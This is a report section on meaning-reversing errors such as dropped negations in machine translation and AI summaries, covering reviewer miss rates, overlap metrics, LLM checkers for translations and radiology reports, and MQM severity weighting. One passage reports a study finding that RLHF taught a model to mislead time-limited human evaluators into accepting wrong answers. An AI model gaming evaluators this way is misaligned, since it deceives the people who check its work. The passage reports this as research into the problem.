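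Highlights raised the overall correction rate for the 13 errors by 16 to 20 percentage points. But most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so asking reviewers whether a tool helps them is a poor way to find out.

The trial also allows a rough comparison between errors of meaning and errors of language, because other translators marked the errors in a sample of the texts before and after editing. For translators who worked without highlights, mistranslations in the two languages combined fell 36%, from 102 to 65, and errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation fell 29%, from 73 to 52. Some of the remaining errors may be ones the translators introduced. So professionals with the source in view didn't fix language at the expense of meaning. This may not apply to a manager who skims a summary without opening the source.

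### Raters who judge fluent and confident text

Companies also use human reviewers to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers they approve of. If these reviewers miss an error, the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested whether an answer's style affects how people judge its errors, using generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of errors, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency.

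For meaning-inverting errors, this probably matters most with modal words. "The lump must be cancer" is more assertive than "The lump might not be cancer", so a rater without the source may prefer it even when it is wrong. A dropped "not" should have no such advantage, because "Ibuprofen is safe for this patient" is no more assertive than "Ibuprofen is not safe for this patient". These are inferences, since the study didn't compare reversed sentences with correct ones.

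Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval favours errors that people miss. They gave people a limited time, such as three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct, before and after RLHF. The training didn't make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

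It is less clear that this would happen with reversed sentences. A wrong answer can become more convincing through better arguments or a more confident tone, and training can reward both. If raters overlook a missing "not", they give the reversed sentence the same score as the correct one, and training neither encourages nor removes the error. Training would favour the reversed version only if raters liked it better, perhaps because it sounds more certain or contains good news. Researchers could check this by having a model summarise the same records before and after RLHF and counting the reversals in each set of summaries.

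## Tests of automatic checkers on reversed meanings

Human reviewers miss many sentences with reversed meanings, so an organisation may want software to check the text too. The simplest checkers count the words a text shares with a correct version. More advanced ones use a language model to check the output, sometimes against its source.

### Counting matching words

An overlap score needs a reference, which is a correct version of the text, usually one that a person wrote. Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "The scan does not show a fracture of the wrist." A model that drops the "not" writes nine words, and all nine are in the reference. Its precision (the share of its words that are in the reference) is 9/9, and its recall (the share of the reference's words that it includes) is 9/10. The F1 score combines the two:

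F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95

BLEU, for years the standard measure in machine translation, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words and penalises outputs shorter than the reference. The table gives both scores for three possible outputs.

| Output | Problem | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan does show a fracture of the wrist. | Reversed meaning | 0.95 | 0.67 |
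| The scan do not show a fracture of the wrist. | Bad grammar | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The scan shows no sign of a broken wrist. | None | 0.53 | 0 |

The reversed sentence scores far higher than the correct rewording on both measures, and on F1 it also scores higher than the sentence with bad grammar. BLEU drops more when "not" is missing because the gap breaks up several runs of words, but a wrong "do" lowers it nearly as much. In a 200-word document, one missing "not" would leave F1 above 0.99.

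Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, report that Twitter's translation tool turned an Arabic tweet that said "may God not forgive you" into "may God forgive you". METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches, scored this translation 0.91 and the correct one 0.99. It gives less weight to grammatical words, including "not".

They also edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. For example, they changed "the staff was so horrible to us" to "so nice to us", which reverses the opinion, or to "so horrible to him", which doesn't. For BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, the average scores for the two kinds of edit differed by at most 3 points out of 100. BERTScore uses a language model to turn words into numbers that reflect their meaning, but opposites such as "great" and "terrible" get similar numbers because they appear in similar sentences. One translated tweet in which "happiness" had become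 "anger" scored 0.89 on BERTScore, while a correct translation of another tweet scored 0.52. BERTScore did better on average with tweets translated from English, where its scores fell steadily as sentiment errors increased.

These scores can also mislead people choosing a translation system. Hossain and colleagues found that, in many language directions, BLEU, METEOR and a third measure, chrF++, agreed less with human rankings of systems when the sentences contained negation.

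### Metrics based on language models

Newer metrics use language models trained to predict human ratings of quality. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) reported in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that these metrics still responded too weakly to negation. They wrote a program that negates sentences, used it to build a training set, and retrained a metric called BLEURT. The new version did far better on negated sentences and about as well as before on other changes, so the right training data can fix much of the problem.

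Most documents that need review have a source but no reference translation, so a useful metric must compare the output with the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested whether metrics do this by corrupting the source texts. Scores from COMET, a widely used metric, barely changed. A newer metric, xCOMET-XXL, responded strongly, but in 96% of 6,902 examples it responded even more to a corrupted reference. The corruptions did not reverse the meaning, so the test doesn't show how often xCOMET-XXL would catch a reversal.

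### The 2021 task on critical translation errors

In 2021, WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, challenged research teams to build systems that detect critical errors. Specia's guidelines list five kinds:

- adding, removing or changing toxic language
- creating a risk to health or safety
- changing a name
- reversing a negation or sentiment
- changing a number, date or unit

A translation reverses a negation or sentiment if it adds or removes a negation, "with or without an explicit negation word", or if it makes a positive sentence negative or a negative one positive. For instance, "I just edited it" became "I never edited it". In a product review, advice to throw the product in "your garbage" became advice to throw it in "your basket", which turns a warning into a recommendation. But "I did not say this" is an acceptable translation of "I never said this", because it keeps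 the main meaning.

Professional translators compared the translations with their sources and sorted the errors into these categories. The competing systems only had to detect whether a sentence contained any critical error, so their results don't show how well they found reversals.

In *INVAR-Agri*, a study of translated farm machinery manuals (Oksanen, 2026), the best system for English to German reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55. This measure accounts for both misses and false alarms, and it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect system. For example, if 200 of 1,000 sentences had critical errors, a system that caught 130 of them and wrongly flagged 75 correct sentences would score about 0.55.

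A follow-up task in 2022 used a different kind of text and different annotations. According to WMT, a baseline system trained to find critical errors scored 0.89 on the English–German development data, while one without this training seems to have scored 0.11. *CometKiwi* (2022) describes an entry that also lacked this training and used a model built to rate general quality. The gap suggests that a model can be good at rating translations overall and still be poor at finding those with critical errors.

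General-purpose language models could check translations without special training, but not well at first. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 50 faulty translations from the 2022 task, including some with negation errors. The stronger models found most of the errors but could miss more than a quarter of them, and they also flagged many correct passages.

### A checker trained on reversed instructions

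Oksanen's study provides the most direct test of a checker on the kinds of error this report covers. Its test set has 5,332 errors in 24 languages, planted in text from two manuals by one manufacturer. Some errors remove a negation, so a power supply that "must not be connected" during fitting "may be connected". Others weaken "must" to "should" or "may", remove a condition such as "after cleaning", or replace a word with its opposite.

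Oksanen used EuroLLM, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, as a direct checker and as a back-translator. The direct checker reads the English text and the translation together and reports any difference. The back-translator turns the translation back into English so that someone who reads only English can compare it with the original. Oksanen trained a separate copy of the model for each job on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. An automatic rule made the comparison in place of an English reader.

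| Item | Direct checker, before training | Direct checker, after | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 28% | 98% | 85% | 66% |
| "Must" weakened | 20% | 96% | 94% | 30% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 17% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Condition removed | 3% | 97% | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Unchanged text flagged | 19% | 3% | 24% | 17% |

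The first four rows show the share of planted errors that each method found. Before training, the direct checker did no better than chance overall, since it flagged 19% of both the planted errors and the unchanged text. After training, it found nearly all the reversed and weakened instructions, even though different models planted the training and test errors.

Training made the back-translator worse because it learned to produce the usual wording of manuals. An Estonian text that said used oil "should" be collected came back into English with "must", so an English reader would have missed the error. Meanwhile, the COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a manufacturer relying on it would have thought its safety check was improving.

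The direct checker did much worse on real translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages, but Oksanen read them and found that only one differed from the English. In ten of the false alarms, the checker had treated "tulee", an ordinary Finnish way of expressing obligation, as meaning "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the translator had expressed the same restriction differently. The checker had learned what planted errors look like, and human translators often produce similar wording without changing the meaning.

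The 98% for negations may also be somewhat inflated. Removing a "not" sometimes produced an absurd instruction, such as one to transport people on the machine, and a checker may catch these more easily than plausible reversals.

### Language models checking radiology reports

In Gertz and colleagues' radiology experiment, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors and senior radiologists found 89.3%. Later studies separate out the errors closest to reversals.

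Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, put 397 errors into 100 reports and left 20 reports unchanged. In 63 of the errors, a missing or added word in the report's conclusion altered its meaning. GPT-4o found 93% of these, Llama 3 found 85%, GPT-4 found 81% and Mixtral found 75%. In 80 checks of the unchanged reports, the four models raised one false alarm. But the researchers prompted the models to look for missing and added words that alter the meaning, and every faulty report had at least two errors, so the models had more cues that something was wrong than they would in routine work.

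A checker's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* counts writing "fracture" instead of "no fracture" as an omission, along with other missing words. Without worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 found 3 of the 12 omissions. With six example reports in the prompt, it found all 12, while the share of reports with a false alarm rose only from 4% to 5%. The original prompt had described an omission as a mismatch between the findings and the diagnosis, so the examples may have shown the model what else to look for.

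In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports. The table gives the range of detection rates across CT, MRI and X-ray reports.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent diagnosis | "Stable" cancer becomes "progressive" | 71–89% | 55–79% |
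| Wrong recommendation | "No follow-up necessary" becomes a call for an urgent scan | 72–85% | 62–73% |
| Wrong location | A lesion moves from the right side to the left | 49–82% | 34–67% |
| Impossible finding | "Calcifications" become "metal calcifications" | 34–48% | 25–40% |

The examples in the top two rows are close to reversals, and GPT-4.1 did best in these two categories. But all 1,024 reports in the test were faulty, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. GPT-4.1 answered "no" fairly often, so it wasn't flagging everything, but it might still have flagged many correct reports if the test had included any. When it flagged an inconsistent diagnosis, it named the right type of error only 56–80% of the time, so it may sometimes have flagged something else in the report.

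Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues also compare one of GPT-4.1's results with a "human" detection rate of 82.7%. That figure is GPT-4's, not the radiologists'.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real errors in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. They compared five models on 10,000 reports and chose Qwen3, which was more accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then ran it on 95,582 reports, of which 4.6% contained an error. One error category covers contradictions, such as a report that describes a clear fracture line but concludes that there is no definite fracture. Qwen3 found 93% of these, and 75% of its flags in this category were correct.

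Three radiologists and Qwen3 also checked 300 faulty reports. Qwen3 found and correctly categorised 96% of the errors, while the radiologists did so for 45–67% and took about ten times as long. The radiologists had to use an unfamiliar set of categories, so they may have noticed some of the remaining errors but miscategorised them.

In all these radiology tests, the models were given only the report. They could catch "no fracture" in the conclusion if the findings described a fracture, but not if the error was consistent throughout the report. The two senior radiologists who set the reference labels in the study by Wang and colleagues had no scans either, so a consistently reversed report would count as correct. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better at spotting contradictions but would still need the scan to find a consistent reversal.

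### Model judges and changes of strength

Researchers often use language models as judges to accept or reject text, and some of these judges accept changes in how strong a statement is. Oksanen tested Clef, a model that Cloudflare released in 2026 for making such decisions. Clef treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning, and its verdicts on weakened obligations matched Oksanen's only 44% of the time.

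In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), one judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58–68% of edited reviews in which the researchers had deliberately changed the strength of an opinion. Requiring a second judge, usually Qwen3-32B, to accept the edit as well lowered the rate to 18% or less. On another set of edits, which people had labelled, requiring both judges to accept an edit led to the rejection of 84% of the bad ones but also half of the good ones.

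A fair test of judges must keep them from spotting the edit by superficial clues. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives a procedure for this, in which a model rewrites a scientific sentence so that it claims more than the evidence supports. The model may widen the claim in only one respect, and it must keep the facts and style the same and the length about the same. The same procedure could produce pairs in which "need not" becomes "must not".

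### When a reviewer and a checker miss the same errors

A checker adds to human review only by catching errors that the reviewer misses. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 reversed sentences, and the reviewer and the checker each miss 30. If their misses are independent, the checker misses 30% of the reviewer's 30, so 9 reversals go undetected. If they miss the same sentences, all 30 go undetected, as many as with the reviewer alone.

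Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

share that escapes both = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 30% of reversals, the share that both miss is 9% plus 21% times r, where r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss about 20 of 100 reversals, more than twice the 9 they would miss if their misses were independent.

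There is little evidence on how strongly misses correlate for reversed sentences. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports a kappa of 0.42–0.57 for agreement between DeepSeek-R1 and individual radiologists without example reports, and 0.09–0.45 with them. Kappa equals r when the two miss rates are equal, so correlations in this range would leave 11 to 21 of the 100 reversals undetected. But the radiology figures cover every type of error, and the overlap for reversals could be larger or smaller.

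Human reviewers and automatic checkers are likely to miss some of the same errors. If both see only the output, both will accept a plausible reversal. Both also rely on expectations. Readers tend to see what they think the writer meant, and *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that models favour familiar answers even when a "not" rules them out. With back-translation, the reviewer depends entirely on the software, so once it has restored the "must", even a careful English reader can't find the error.

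The figure of 9 also assumes that the reviewer corrects everything the checker flags. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, most of the translators who saw automatic highlights still left the missing negation uncorrected. If the reviewer ignores half of the useful flags, about 20 reversals remain instead of 9. People may also come to trust the label "Same meaning" and skim the passages that carry it, as Oksanen warns. If this doubled the reviewer's miss rate to 60%, 18 reversals would remain even if the misses were independent and the reviewer acted on every flag.

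An organisation can measure how much its reviewers' misses overlap with its checker's by giving both the same seeded reversals separately and recording which sentences each one misses. Total miss rates aren't enough to choose a checker. If a reviewer misses 30% of reversals, a checker that misses the same 30% catches nothing the reviewer missed, while one that misses 40% independently would reduce the undetected reversals to 12% of the total.

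## How much weight to give errors that reverse meaning

Neither reviewers nor automatic checkers catch every reversed sentence, so an organisation has to decide how much of its limited review time to spend on these errors. It also has to decide how many penalty points to give a reversal when it scores a text or compares two models. Translation companies and researchers already use point systems, though none of those described below accounts for how often reviewers miss an error.

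### Severity weights in translation scoring

A widely used system is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which dates from 2014. An evaluator marks each error in a sample of text and records its type and severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four levels of severity and their default penalty points:

- Neutral (0 points): a matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault.
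- Minor (1 point): an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5 points): an error that seriously affects these things, for example through a significant change in meaning.
- Critical (25 points): an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

"Ibuprofen is safe for this patient" is a critical error if the patient can't take ibuprofen. A dropped "not" in a sentence about the hospital canteen's menu might be only a major error, or even a minor one.

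Lommel and colleagues say the points for an error should rise exponentially with its severity, but organisations can choose their own numbers. They can also give each type of error its own weight, so that an accuracy error in a contract counts for more than a style error.

Many have changed these weights. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, kept 1 point for minor errors and 5 for major ones but dropped the critical level, because what counts as critical often depends on the context. They reserved 25 points for passages too garbled to analyse. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling translation systems apart. Their weight is therefore good for comparing systems, but it isn't an estimate of how much harm an error does.

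*xCOMET* (2023) describes an automatic metric that gives critical errors 10 points. *LQM* (2026) returns to weights of 1, 5 and 25. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses 50, 150 and 1,500. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that rates errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings.

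The table shows how many of the slightest ordinary errors it would take to equal one missing "not" that endangers a patient.

| Scheme | Points for a slight error | Points for a dangerous missing "not" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation | 50 | 1,500 | 30 |
| MQM default, *LQM* | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| *xCOMET* | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) | 5 | 5 (50 for punctuation) |
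| *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Leaving punctuation aside, the ratios for the same error range from 4 to 30, so there is no standard weight for an organisation to adopt.

### How an average hides one reversed sentence

In its basic form, an MQM score subtracts the penalty points per 100 words from 100:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / words)

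A 5,000-word manual with one critical error and no other errors loses 25 points and scores 99.5. In Lommel and colleagues' main example, the pass mark is 99, which allows a loss of 10 points per 1,000 words. Their example of a stricter pass mark, for legal translation, is 99.5. The manual passes both, since a score equal to the pass mark passes. If it had 51 typos and no critical error, it would score 98.98 and fail both.

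The result also depends on length. The same critical error in a 1,000-word text lowers the score to 97.5, which fails. With a pass mark of 99, any text of 2,500 words or more can contain one critical error and still pass if it has no other errors. The European Parliament's formula also depends on length. If the error type has a weight of 1, one critical error gives a mark of 0 in a sample of 1,500 characters and 90 in a sample of 15,000.

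Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. They therefore propose a curve that allows more penalty points for longer texts, but not in proportion to their length. This makes the score stricter for long texts with many errors, but a single reversal of meaning can still have little effect on a long document's score.

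### Calculating the harm that remains after review

A severity weight describes an error that reaches a reader. To work out how much harm reaches readers in total, we also need to know how common each type of error is and how often reviewers miss it. Residual harm is the expected harm from errors that remain after review:

H = N × Σ (rᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ)

N is the number of sentences. For each error type i, rᵢ is the number of errors per sentence, mᵢ is the fraction of those errors that reviewers miss, and hᵢ is the harm one missed error does. The formula assumes that harms add up and that reviewers don't introduce new errors.

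Here is an example with 10,000 sentences and two types of error.

| Quantity | Inversions | Fluency errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 43 | 200 | 43 from the 0.43% negation rate in Asgari and colleagues' study of GPT-4's clinical notes; 200 assumed |
| Detection rate | 35% | 90% | Both assumed |
| Errors after review | 28 | 20 | Calculated |
| Harm per error | 25 | 1 | Both assumed, using MQM's points for critical and minor errors |
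| Harm before review | 1,075 | 200 | Calculated |
| Harm after review | 699 | 20 | Calculated |

The inversions account for about 5 times as much harm as the fluency errors before review and about 35 times as much after it. The reviewers in this example fix 195 of the 243 errors, or 80%, but remove only 44% of the harm. Their manager would see a much cleaner text and might think it was also much safer.

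The detection rates are guesses, but they are close to those in the studies of reviewers, where physicians caught about a third of faulty drafts and senior radiologists caught 89% of planted errors. The 90% rate may still be too high for fluency errors, since translators who worked without highlights reduced them by only 29%.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, which changes both detection rates.

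| Change | Harm ratio before review | Harm ratio after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 35 |
| An inversion does 5 points of harm | 1.1 | 7 |
| An inversion does 100 points of harm | 21.5 | 140 |
| Reviewers find 60% of inversions | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reviewers find 80% of fluency errors | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Reviewers find 95% of fluency errors | 5.4 | 70 |
| Reviewers find 58% of inversions and 29% of fluency errors | 5.4 | 3.2 |

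Review multiplies the ratio by the miss rate for inversions divided by the miss rate for fluency errors. In the original example, this multiplier is 0.65 / 0.10, or 6.5. If reviewers miss both types equally often, the ratio stays the same.

The ratio falls in the last row, which uses the results of the translators who worked without highlights. So the jump from 5 to 35 depends on people being much better at catching fluency errors than inversions. That is likely for someone who reads only the output, but less certain for professionals who compare every sentence with its source. Inversions still do more harm than fluency errors in every row.

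The ratio is useful for deciding where to look, but it is a poor target. When reviewers go from finding 90% of fluency errors to 95%, the ratio doubles even though less harm remains. An organisation that wants to know whether its process is improving should track the total remaining harm, which is 719 points in the original example.

### Scoring a text before and after review

Only some scores should include miss rates. An organisation choosing between two models whose drafts will all be reviewed should include them. An inversion in a draft has a 65% chance of reaching a reader, so its penalty should be 25 × 0.65 = 16.25 points. A fluency error has a 10% chance, so its penalty should be 0.1 points.

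This can change which model looks better, as two made-up drafts of equal length show.

| Draft | Inversions | Fluency errors | Severity alone | Severity × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 120 | 67 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 130 | 40.5 |

A has the lower penalty if we count severity alone, but B will do less harm after review, because reviewers will remove most of its 80 fluency errors. If the organisation plans to publish the drafts without review, every error will reach a reader and A is the better choice.

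Each error that remains in a text after human review should count at its full severity of 25 or 1, because reviewers have already missed it. Multiplying by the miss rate again would wrongly reduce the weight of an inversion that has reached a reader or is about to.

MQM multiplies each error's severity by a weight for its type, and this weight can account for the miss rate. An organisation could make "reversed meaning" a separate type and give it a weight of 0.65 when it scores drafts and 1 when it scores finished texts.

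An auditor still has to find the errors in the finished text, and will miss some too. An auditor who normally catches 35% of reversals and finds 7 should estimate that there were about 20. That estimate is probably too low if the auditor tends to miss the same errors as the reviewers.

### Where to spend another hour of review

Extra review time should go to the check that averts the most harm per minute:

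harm averted per minute = errors remaining × share the check catches × harm per error / minutes

After the review in the example, 28 inversions and 20 fluency errors remain. Suppose a second pass catches the same share of each type as the first did, and that comparing a sentence with its source takes 20 seconds, while reading it for grammar and spelling takes 5 seconds. All these figures are assumptions.

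| Second pass | Harm averted | Hours | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 10,000 sentences with the source | 245 | 56 | 4.4 |
| Compare only the 2,500 whose source has a negation | 245 | 14 | 17.6 |
| Read all 10,000 sentences for fluency | 18 | 14 | 1.3 |

The 2,500 figure comes from the estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation. The middle row also assumes that every inversion comes from one of these sentences. This overstates their share, because a model can also add a "not" or change "only if" to "if".

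Comparing every sentence with its source takes four times as long as reading for fluency, but it averts more than three times as much harm per hour. Even a perfect fluency pass could avert only 20 points of harm. The result depends most on whether the second pass finds errors that the first one missed. If the same person reads the text in the same way and catches only 10% of the remaining inversions, a full comparison averts about 1.3 points per hour, no better than the fluency pass. A different reviewer or a different kind of check is therefore a better use of the time than asking the same person to read the text again.

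There is a little evidence on how time and detection trade off. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared full MQM marking with a simpler method. In the simpler method, people mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into types, then score the passage from 0 to 100. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

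| Method | Typical time per paragraph | Nonsense marked | Garbled version scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MQM | 49 seconds | 76% | 78% |
| Simpler method | 34 seconds | 56% | 86% |

People mark about the same amount of nonsense per minute with either method. They find more in total with full MQM, so it is the better choice when an organisation can check only a few important documents. With the simpler method, people often lowered the score without marking the nonsense. This is enough to rank systems, but someone correcting a text needs to know where the error is.

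### Measuring detection and error rates

An organisation can replace the assumed figures with its own. To estimate the detection rate for inversions, it can plant reversals in real documents and count how many its reviewers find. Suppose they find 14 of 40, or 35%. With so few seeded errors, the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

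With p = 0.35, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 22% to 50%. In the example, any detection rate in this range gives a harm ratio after review of between 27 and 42. Forty seeded errors are therefore enough to show that inversions deserve most of the extra attention, but too few to show that new training has raised detection from 35% to 45%. If reviewers find 70 of 200 seeded errors, the interval narrows to about 29–42%.

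The formula treats the 40 results as independent. If they all come from one reviewer, the organisation learns little about that reviewer's colleagues, so it is better to spread the errors over many people and documents. The organisation should also plant fluency errors, count false alarms on unchanged sentences and decide beforehand what counts as a find. For instance, lowering a document's overall score shouldn't count if nobody corrects the sentence. The organisation must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before a document goes out.

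To estimate how often a model reverses a sentence, reviewers have to compare a random sample of unedited output with its source. If they find no reversals in n sentences, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is the value of r that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers find no reversals in n sentences, the 95% upper limit on the reversal rate is close to 3/n. For 700 sentences the limit is about 0.43%, so a clean sample of that size is only just enough to suggest that a model is better than GPT-4 was on the clinical notes. This assumes the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 35% of reversals, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

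Samples large enough for an average quality score are often much too small for assessing errors that reverse meaning. Lommel and colleagues cite a finding that a score becomes fairly stable above about 200 sentences. If 0.43% of sentences contain a reversal, there is a 42% chance that a sample of 200 contains none.

Harm is the hardest input to measure. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is a good model. But even the same person can judge severity differently at different times. When Kocmi and colleagues had people repeat their MQM marking two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped with ones they had marked before, and only 17% both overlapped and had the same severity. It therefore makes sense to have at least two people judge the severity of serious errors, and to try several harm values in the formula, as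 in the table above.

### A separate limit for serious errors

One way to stop an average from hiding a reversal is to fail any document that contains a critical error, whatever its score. Lommel and colleagues say that many quality systems already do this.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* shows how much difference the weighting can make. Specialists scored 60 AI translations of passages by Galen with MQM's default weights and failed those that scored below 87. They then recalculated the pass rates with an added rule that any critical error meant failure.

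| Work | Passed on score alone | Passed with the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| A collection of drug recipes | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Nine of the 60 translations had passed despite a critical error. The passages were only about 215 words long, so the average can hide a serious error even in a short text. Most of the errors in the drug recipes were wrong terms, not reversals, but an average can hide a reversal in the same way. The researchers recommend the strict rule for readers who can't check the Greek, but they think the score alone may be a better guide for experts who can correct an isolated error themselves.

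However, the rule doesn't help anyone find a reversal. If 0.43% of sentences are reversed, about 58% of 200-sentence reports contain at least one reversal. Reviewers who catch 35% of reversals would find one in only 26% of reports, so more than half of the reports with a reversal would still pass. A limit therefore works best with a check that raises the detection rate.

Al Sharou and Specia suggest having annotators mark only critical errors, because minor ones rarely stop people from using a translation. This would leave more time for comparing sentences with the source. Annotators still need training, though, because some in the study labelled errors as critical by their own judgement instead of following the guidelines.

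### Checking small words against the source

A reviewer could stop at each "not", "no", "only", "unless", "must" and "may" in the source, find the matching sentence in the output, and check whether it has the same meaning and whether the word applies to the same part of the sentence. The reviewer could then repeat the check from the output to the source to catch any of these words that the model added.

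Starting from the source matters most for a dropped "not", because the word appears only in the source. Highlighting the translation didn't help the professional translators restore the "No" in "No significant differences were found", but marking that word in the source would at least have shown them what to look for.

None of the reviewer studies described earlier tested this method, so the case for it rests on that reasoning. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4o did well at finding missing and added words in radiology reports when its prompt told it to look for them. But that test didn't compare the results with those from a prompt without the instruction, and people may respond to instructions differently.

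A list of words will also miss some inversions, since it can't include every word like "refuse" or "absent". Reviewers who rely on the list might read the other sentences less carefully. So they should use it in addition to an ordinary comparison, at least for documents in which an error could hurt someone.

### Restating a rule in another form

"The patient need not fast" and "The patient must not fast" look almost the same. Restating them as "Fasting: optional" and "Fasting: forbidden" makes the difference much easier to see. One person could restate the obligations in the source this way, another could restate those in the output, and they could then compare the two lists. Conditions need their own column, so that "only if the scan is clear" doesn't become "if the scan is clear".

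The evidence for restating comes from studies of back-translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients machine translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. The physicians first decided without help, then decided again with either a back-translation or an automatic judgement of how well the translation kept the meaning.

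| Sentence | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with automatic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained your knee | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics at set doses | 94% | 53% |
| You may take Norco, but do not drink or drive | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation helped the physicians catch the riskier errors. The automatic judgement was less reliable for those errors, partly because it had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the source. But back-translation didn't significantly improve the physicians' decisions overall, and it worked less well than the automatic judgement when the translation was fine. The low score for the ibuprofen sentence is a reason for caution, since reviewers most need to get instructions like that right, though one sentence can't show whether the prohibition itself caused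 the low score.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested more ways of presenting the information. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were unsafe to share. Back-translations, written explanations and tables of questions and answers all improved people's decisions, but highlighting errors didn't. The tables worked best overall, and people found them the least tiring. Even so, people were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones.

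Each table listed questions about the English text, with one answer from the original and another from the back-translation. The method comes from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). A language model lists the facts in the source, writes questions about them and answers each question twice. The software then scores the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.82 for translations with planted spelling errors and 0.50 for those in which a word or phrase had a different meaning. Unlike an ordinary overlap score, this measure separates harmless errors from serious ones fairly well.

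These altered phrases weren't all reversals, so the choice of question could matter a lot. The answer to "What should patients avoid?" might be "ibuprofen" for both texts, even if one of them says to take it. The answer to "May this patient take ibuprofen?" would be "no" for one and "yes" for the other. An organisation that uses this method for rules should ask whether each action is required, optional or forbidden.

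Restating can also go wrong, since back-translation can hide a weakened "must" and a model may misread the source twice. A person should therefore restate, directly from the source, the rules where a mistake could do the most harm. This would take too long for a whole document, but a contract or discharge leaflet may have only a few such rules. Restating those few rules is probably the best use of the method, although neither study tested it on summaries in the same language.

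### Objections to fixed weights

The most serious objection is that harm depends on an error's consequences, not its grammar. A dropped "not" in a sentence about parking may annoy someone, while a wrong dose can kill a patient without reversing the sentence's meaning. For this reason, MQM defines severity by effect, and Freitag and colleagues left a critical severity level out of their general-use scheme.

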